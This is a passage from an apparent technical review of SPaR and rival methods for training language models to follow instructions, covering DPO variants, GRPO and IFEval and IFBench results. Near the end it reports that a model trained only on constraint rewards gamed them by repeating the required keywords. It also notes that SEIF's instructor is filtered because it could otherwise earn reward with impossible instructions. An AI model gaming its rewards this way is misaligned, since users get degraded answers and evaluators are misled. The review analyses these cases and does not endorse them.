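Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the values of $r$ for the chosen and rejected answers. DPO can bring its loss close to zero by making the rejected answer extremely unlikely, even if the chosen answer does not become more likely. Under APO-zero, the rejected answer's term cannot fall below zero, so the loss still depends on whether the chosen answer has become more likely.

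D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' results don't show that SPaR would do better with independent samples. Their revised answers came from GPT-4-Turbo, a stronger model, and the model being trained initially gave them low probability. Their prompts covered general tasks, and their DPO loss had no SFT term. They used the same $\beta$ and initial learning rate as SPaR but trained for much longer, making 18 passes over 32,000 pairs compared with SPaR's single pass over about 15,000. In their runs, DPO at first behaved like APO-zero and only later lowered the probability of both answers. SPaR's training may end before that happens.

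### Corrected answers and dropped constraints

He, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models on corrected answers eight months before SPaR, in *From Complex to Simple*. They used DPO with an added SFT term. They wrote 1,467 instructions, mostly with three to five constraints that a script could check. LLaMA2-13B-Chat answered them, the script found the failed constraints, and GPT-3.5-Turbo corrected those one at a time. The final version became the chosen answer, and the original and each intermediate version became rejected answers. They added the SFT term, with the same weight as the DPO loss, because DPO alone could leave both the chosen and rejected answers with a low probability.

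Correcting answers worked better than asking the stronger model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, for new ones. Only 35% of the corrected answers met every constraint, but that was higher than the 22% for GPT-3.5-Turbo's own answers.

The preference pairs added less than the corrected answers did. SFT on the corrected answers alone raised the 13B model's share of fully correct IFEval prompts from 29.9% to 46.2%, and DPO with the SFT term raised it to 48.2%. For a Mistral model, the two methods differed by 0.2 points. On CELLO, a Chinese test with mostly different constraints, the 13B model scored 56.1 after SFT and 44.2 after the combined training. He et al. suggest that DPO may generalize less well to unfamiliar data. Their training constraints were of the same types as IFEval's, which makes the IFEval gains easier to achieve.

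In *MuSC*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) create preference pairs without judging or repairing answers. They split an instruction into its constraints, randomly drop some, and have the model answer both the full and the shortened instruction. The answer to the full instruction is treated as chosen and the other as rejected. They also weight each token by how much the model's uncertainty about it differs between the two instructions, so that training concentrates on words connected to the dropped constraints.

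This method raised the share of FollowBench instructions that Llama-3-8B-Instruct followed completely from 62.4% to 66.7% or 66.9%, depending on the source of the instructions. The two answers don't have to tell the same story, so near-copies don't seem to be necessary. A consistent difference in the constraints may be enough, if the other differences are random. Huang and colleagues find independent samples too similar to provide a real contrast between success and failure, which is the opposite of Cheng and colleagues' complaint.

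They also tested Self-Correct, a method in which the model writes an answer and then corrects it to make a pair. Self-Correct lowered the FollowBench score to 54.4% with one set of instructions and 60.1% with the other. Huang and colleagues think the model was probably unable to correct its own answers to complex instructions. SPaR counters this weakness with tree search and, for its smaller models, with example corrections from GPT-4o-mini.

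## Judging the result: IFEval, rival methods and later tests

The refiner misjudges too many answers for its judgments to show whether the actor has improved. Cheng and colleagues therefore tested the actor mainly on IFEval, where short programs grade every answer.

### How IFEval and FollowBench score answers

Zhou and colleagues wrote IFEval's prompts by attaching one to three randomly chosen constraints to simple tasks. They used a language model to remove illogical combinations and rephrase the rest, then checked every prompt by hand.

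The loose check runs on eight versions of the answer: the original and copies with the formatting asterisks, the first line, the last line, or some combination of these removed. If any version passes, the constraint counts as met. This prevents failures caused only by an opening like "Sure, here it is:", but an answer that is too long can also pass, because deleting a line may bring it under the word limit.

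IFEval measures the share of constraints a model meets and the share of prompts on which it meets every constraint. Each share has a strict and a loose version, and the IFEval average is the mean of these four scores. All four come from the same answers, so averaging them does little to reduce the effect of chance.

FollowBench's softer constraints fall into five categories: content, situation, style, format and adherence to given examples. The benchmark adds constraints at each of its five difficulty levels. Cheng and colleagues report the average share of constraints a model meets.

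### The actor's scores

The table gives the IFEval average at each stage.

| Starting model | Untrained (%) | After SFT (%) | Round one (%) | Round two (%) | Round three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 77.9 | 78.0 | 80.3 | 81.1 | 81.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 65.8 | 70.8 | 72.0 | 75.5 |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 74.2 | 74.7 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 79.1 |
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 83.4 | – | 84.9 | 85.8 | 86.1 |

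All four models improved in each of the three rounds, which is unlikely to be luck, even though some of the gains were small.

The 70B model is again the clearest test of self-improvement because it had no teacher. It gained 2.7 points on IFEval and 3.5 on FollowBench (from 70.8% to 74.3%). Mistral gained 18.0 points on IFEval, but 8.3 of those came from the teacher's examples.

SFT left LLaMA3-8B-Instruct's average score almost unchanged because two opposite changes offset each other. The share of prompts with every constraint met rose from 70.6% to 73.4% on the strict check and fell from 77.6% to 75.4% on the loose one. The original model probably added opening lines or formatting that the loose check removes, and the teacher's examples taught it to stop. The three rounds of DPO then raised the strict score by 4.6 points and the loose score by 4.5, so they improved more than formatting.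 Over the whole of training, however, the loose score rose by only 2.3 points, a fairly small improvement for a user who doesn't mind a stray opening line.

On FollowBench, the 8B model's score rose from 63.5% to 66.8% after SFT and to 68.8% after round three, so 3.3 points of the 5.3-point gain came from the teacher's examples.

The training did not noticeably damage other skills. Cheng and colleagues averaged scores on four tests: GSM8K (school mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia), MMLU (academic knowledge) and HumanEval (programming). The 8B model averaged 67.6% before training, 69.3% after SFT and 69.2% after round three. The improvement came from SFT and was mostly in programming, and the self-play rounds barely changed the average.

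SPaR can also use tree search when it answers a user. The refiner checks the actor's answer and repairs it before the user sees it. This raised the 8B model's IFEval average from 81.8% to 83.7% and its FollowBench score from 68.8% to 69.4%. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, tree search improved more slowly than best-of-N as the number of generated answers grew, but eventually scored higher. Tree search takes many model calls per request instead of one.

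### The comparison with GPT-4-Turbo

Cheng and colleagues report an IFEval average of 81.3% for GPT-4-Turbo, half a point below the score of their 8B actor. Their figure matches the mean of the four scores that Zhou and colleagues published for GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues collected the model's answers in November 2023 and called it only "GPT-4". OpenAI released its first preview of GPT-4-Turbo that month, so it is unclear which model Zhou and colleagues tested.

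Whichever it was, the lead is too small to mean much. On the strict check, the actor met every constraint in about six more of the 541 prompts than GPT-4 did. The shares of individual constraints met are almost identical. With a true success rate of 80%, the standard error on 541 prompts is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{541}} \approx 0.017,$$

or 1.7 percentage points, more than three times the lead.

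A later measurement puts GPT-4-Turbo ahead. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 84.3% for "GPT-4 (0125)" on the same four-score average. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Turbo* page lists 0125 as the January 2024 preview of GPT-4-Turbo. Its score is above the 8B actor's 81.8% and slightly above the 83.7% with tree search. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, released five months before the SPaR paper, scored 80.4%.

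Scores from different labs are only roughly comparable, though. In *VerIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) measured four scores for Llama 3.1 8B that average 78.7%, 1.7 points below Meta's figure for the same model. SPaR clearly brought an 8B model close to GPT-4 on IFEval, but the evidence doesn't establish that the model overtook GPT-4-Turbo.

Cheng and colleagues also describe the result more broadly as "GPT4-level performance", but FollowBench does not support that. *Self-play with Execution Feedback* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2024) lists scores from the original benchmark of 77.9% for GPT-4 and 72.5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, both higher than the 8B actor's 68.8%. These figures are also a rough guide, because FollowBench scores vary greatly between test runs. Dong and colleagues measured LLaMA3-70B-Instruct at 60.9%, ten points lower than Cheng and colleagues did.

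### Rival self-improvement methods

Cheng and colleagues retrained four earlier methods on the same starting models, with nearly the same number of training examples:

- **SELF** trains a model to criticize and rewrite its own answers, then fine-tunes it on the rewritten ones. It is the closest rival to SPaR because it also learns from repairs, but it doesn't train on the contrast with the failed answer.
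- **Self-Rewarding** has a model score several of its own answers to an instruction. A high-scoring and a low-scoring answer form a preference pair for DPO.
- **Meta-Rewarding** adds a third role to Self-Rewarding, in which the model judges its own judgments. This trains it to be a better judge as well as to write better answers.
- **Humpback** trains a model to write instructions that existing web texts could answer. The texts and their new instructions then serve as examples for SFT.

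| Method | IFEval, LLaMA3-8B (%) | IFEval, Mistral-7B (%) | FollowBench, LLaMA3-8B (%) | FollowBench, Mistral-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPaR, round three | 81.8 | 75.5 | 68.8 | 64.7 |
| SELF | 80.4 | 74.0 | 64.8 | 62.3 |
| Meta-Rewarding | 79.9 | 68.0 | 67.3 | 64.1 |
| Self-Rewarding | 79.3 | 67.4 | 67.0 | 63.6 |
| Humpback | 75.2 | 63.9 | 64.6 | 63.2 |

SPaR has the highest score in every column, but it never leads the best rival by more than 1.5 points. After three rounds, SELF has a higher average than SPaR has after one, with 80.4% against 80.3% on LLaMA and 74.0% against 70.8% on Mistral. Cheng and colleagues report these averages but write that no rival passes SPaR's first round, even after three rounds.

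The comparison with SELF is the most informative about the SPaR paper's main claim. The paper argues that SPaR outperforms SELF because the contrast between a failed answer and its repair contains information that the repair alone does not. SPaR's IFEval lead of about 1.5 points on both models fits this argument but is small enough to have other causes.

Some of SPaR's lead may come from training its actor and refiner as separate copies of the model. SELF, Self-Rewarding and Meta-Rewarding train one model to both answer and judge. Cheng and colleagues found that only SPaR's actor scored above the original LLaMA3-8B-Instruct after the initial fine-tuning, and suggest that adding judging or repair examples makes a model worse at answering. The rival methods therefore started from a lower score.

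A fifth method, AutoIF, looks far worse than it is because it started from a weaker model than SPaR did. Dong and colleagues have a language model write constraints and programs that check them, then test the programs on sample answers. They form preference pairs from answers that pass and answers that fail. Cheng and colleagues list AutoIF's 8B model at 42.5% on IFEval, a figure they copied from Dong and colleagues. AutoIF raised that model's average from 32.1%, starting from the raw LLaMA3-8B, which Meta had not yet trained to follow instructions. SPaR started from the Instruct version, which already scored 77.9%, so the two final scores are not a fair comparison of the methods.

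The 70B results can be compared because AutoIF and SPaR both started from LLaMA3-70B-Instruct, and neither method is clearly better at this size. AutoIF reached an IFEval average of 85.7% and SPaR reached 86.1%, but on FollowBench, AutoIF gained 5.6 points over its own baseline and SPaR gained 3.5.

### Later tests on other benchmarks

Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Instructions are all you need*, compared SPaR's 8B actor with other models on eight benchmarks. The table shows six of those benchmarks. Peng and colleagues trained VerIF-8B by reinforcement learning.

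| Benchmark | What it tests | SPaR-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | VerIF-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (loose, whole prompts) | Constraints that code can check | 82.4 | 73.8 | 87.1 |
| CFBench | A broad range of constraints | 37.0 | 34.0 | 41.0 |
| ComplexBench | Combinations of constraints | 63.8 | 63.6 | 54.7 |
| AgentIF | Instructions for AI agents | 53.6 | 53.4 | 56.6 |
| MultiChallenge | Long conversations | 17.1 | 16.2 | 15.0 |
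| Collie | Precise rules for building a text | 27.7 | 46.5 | 28.3 |

SPaR's large lead over Llama 3.1 on IFEval nearly disappears on most of the other tests, which suggests that its gains are narrow. But this is weak evidence because SPaR started from an older model, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, which nobody in this comparison tested. The difference probably matters, since Meta's Llama team says version 3.1 added support for more languages, longer texts and tool use. In the SEIF paper, Ren and colleagues report that SPaR scored 39.6% on Multi-IF, a multilingual test of conversations, while Llama 3.1 scored 59.5%, but a model built for English would do badly on that test with or without SPaR.

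SPaR's lead on IFEval is uncertain. Its 82.4% matches the figure Cheng and colleagues reported with tree search, and the actor alone scored 79.9%. Peng and colleagues measured Llama 3.1 at 77.3% on the same score, not 73.8%. Using 79.9% and 77.3% reduces SPaR's lead from 8.6 points to 2.6.

In 2025, Ren and colleagues gave better evidence that training on constraints can transfer, since they tested the same model before and after training. They used code to check simple constraints and a small reward model to check the rest. They trained the reward model on answers written with and without a given constraint, much like the pairs in MuSC. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 73.8% to 83.0% on IFEval. It gained much less on unfamiliar tests, rising from 53.4% to 55.1% on AgentIF and from 46.5% to 50.2% on Collie.

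### Instructions that get harder

In SEIF, Ren and colleagues argue that prompts of fixed difficulty, like SPaR's, limit self-play because an improved model learns little from instructions it can already follow. They train a second copy of the model, the instructor, to add constraints that the first copy fails to meet. If the first copy meets a share $A$ of the constraints, the instructor's reward is $1-A$. A filter sets this reward to zero for contradictory or meaningless instructions, since otherwise the instructor could earn a high reward by writing instructions that are impossible to follow.

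They also retrained several of SPaR's rivals on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which starts at 73.9% on the loose IFEval score for whole prompts. SELF reached 76.2%, Self-Rewarding 76.4% and Meta-Rewarding 76.6%. SEIF reached 78.6%, or 75.9% when the instructor did not evolve, so the harder instructions added 2.7 points, or about 15 prompts. They did not retrain SPaR, so its place in this ranking is unknown. SELF beat both rewarding methods in Cheng and colleagues' IFEval results but trailed them here, which suggests that such rankings depend on the starting model and setup.

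SPaR's own results only partly support the argument. The 8B LLaMA model gained 2.3, 0.8 and 0.7 points in successive rounds, as one would expect if the prompts were becoming too easy. But Mistral gained more in round three than in round two, and SEIF's gains on Llama 3.1 also slowed, from 3.1 points to 1.1 and then 0.4.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly trained models directly on the result of a check, without forming preference pairs. Peng and colleagues use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes 16 answers to an instruction, and each receives a reward $r_i$. The algorithm converts the rewards into

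$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

and makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If four of the 16 answers earn a reward of 1 and the others 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each successful answer then gets $A_i = 1.73$ and each failed one $-0.58$.

If all 16 answers fail equally, GRPO has no difference to learn from. SPaR has an advantage here because its refiner can still turn a failed answer into a correct one. GRPO has the advantage of training on fresh answers throughout, instead of on pairs collected at the start of each round.

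VerIF checks length, format and keywords with code, and uses QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, for constraints such as style. To test this division, Peng and colleagues had different judges pick the better of two answers. When the worse answer broke only a length, format or keyword constraint, code chose correctly 60.6% of the time and QwQ-32B 31.5%. Ties presumably counted as errors, since guessing would be right half the time. SPaR's refiner judges these constraints without code, so adding a program to check word counts and keywords would be an obvious improvement.

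Training with VerIF on about 22,000 instructions raised Tulu 3 SFT, an 8B model, from 71.7% to 87.1% on IFEval's loose score for whole prompts. The trained model averaged 88.1% over all four IFEval scores, two points above SPaR's 70B model. But the judge, QwQ-32B, is much larger than the model it was judging, so this is not self-improvement in SPaR's sense.

### IFBench and overfitting

High IFEval scores may reflect training on its 25 constraint types. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) tests this with IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new constraints that code can check. One constraint requires the response to contain two declarative sentences for every question. Tulu 3 8B scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. Some of the drop must come from harder constraints, but Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval.

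They did not test SPaR. Its training constraints came from a general taxonomy instead of IFEval's list, so it may have overfitted less than models trained on that list. Only a test on new constraints could show whether it did.

Pyatkin and colleagues also compared DPO with GRPO on the same prompts and with the same checking programs:

| Training | IFEval (%) | IFBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, starting from the SFT model | 76.9 | 25.2 |
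| GRPO, starting from the SFT model | 85.8 | 28.6 |
| DPO, starting from a DPO-trained model | 79.7 | 29.3 |
| GRPO, starting from a DPO-trained model | 89.7 | 30.6 |

GRPO led DPO by 9 to 10 points on IFEval but by only 1 to 3 on IFBench, so most of its advantage didn't carry over to unfamiliar constraints. The DPO pairs were independent answers from five other models, not refinement pairs. Pyatkin and colleagues had trouble forming these pairs because the models tended to fail on the same hard prompts.

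Rewarding a model only for meeting constraints can also lower the quality of its answers. One model trained this way was given a mathematics problem about a flower shop and a list of required keywords, and it repeated the keywords over and over. After GRPO, the 8B model's score on AlpacaEval 2, which measures the general quality of answers, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Adding a reward for quality brought it back to 31.6 but lowered the IFEval score from 92.2% to 86.1%. SPaR may be less prone to this problem because a repaired answer keeps most of the original text, but Cheng and colleagues did not run a comparable test of quality.

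IFEval now has little room left to separate strong models. In SEIF's comparison from May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 89.1% on the loose score for whole prompts, only two points above VerIF's 8B model. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, listed the open model Qwen3.5-27B at 95.0% in June 2026. IFBench scores are also climbing toward the maximum. When Pyatkin and colleagues introduced the test in July 2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. In November 2026, Grok 4.3 had the highest score on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page, at 83.3%.
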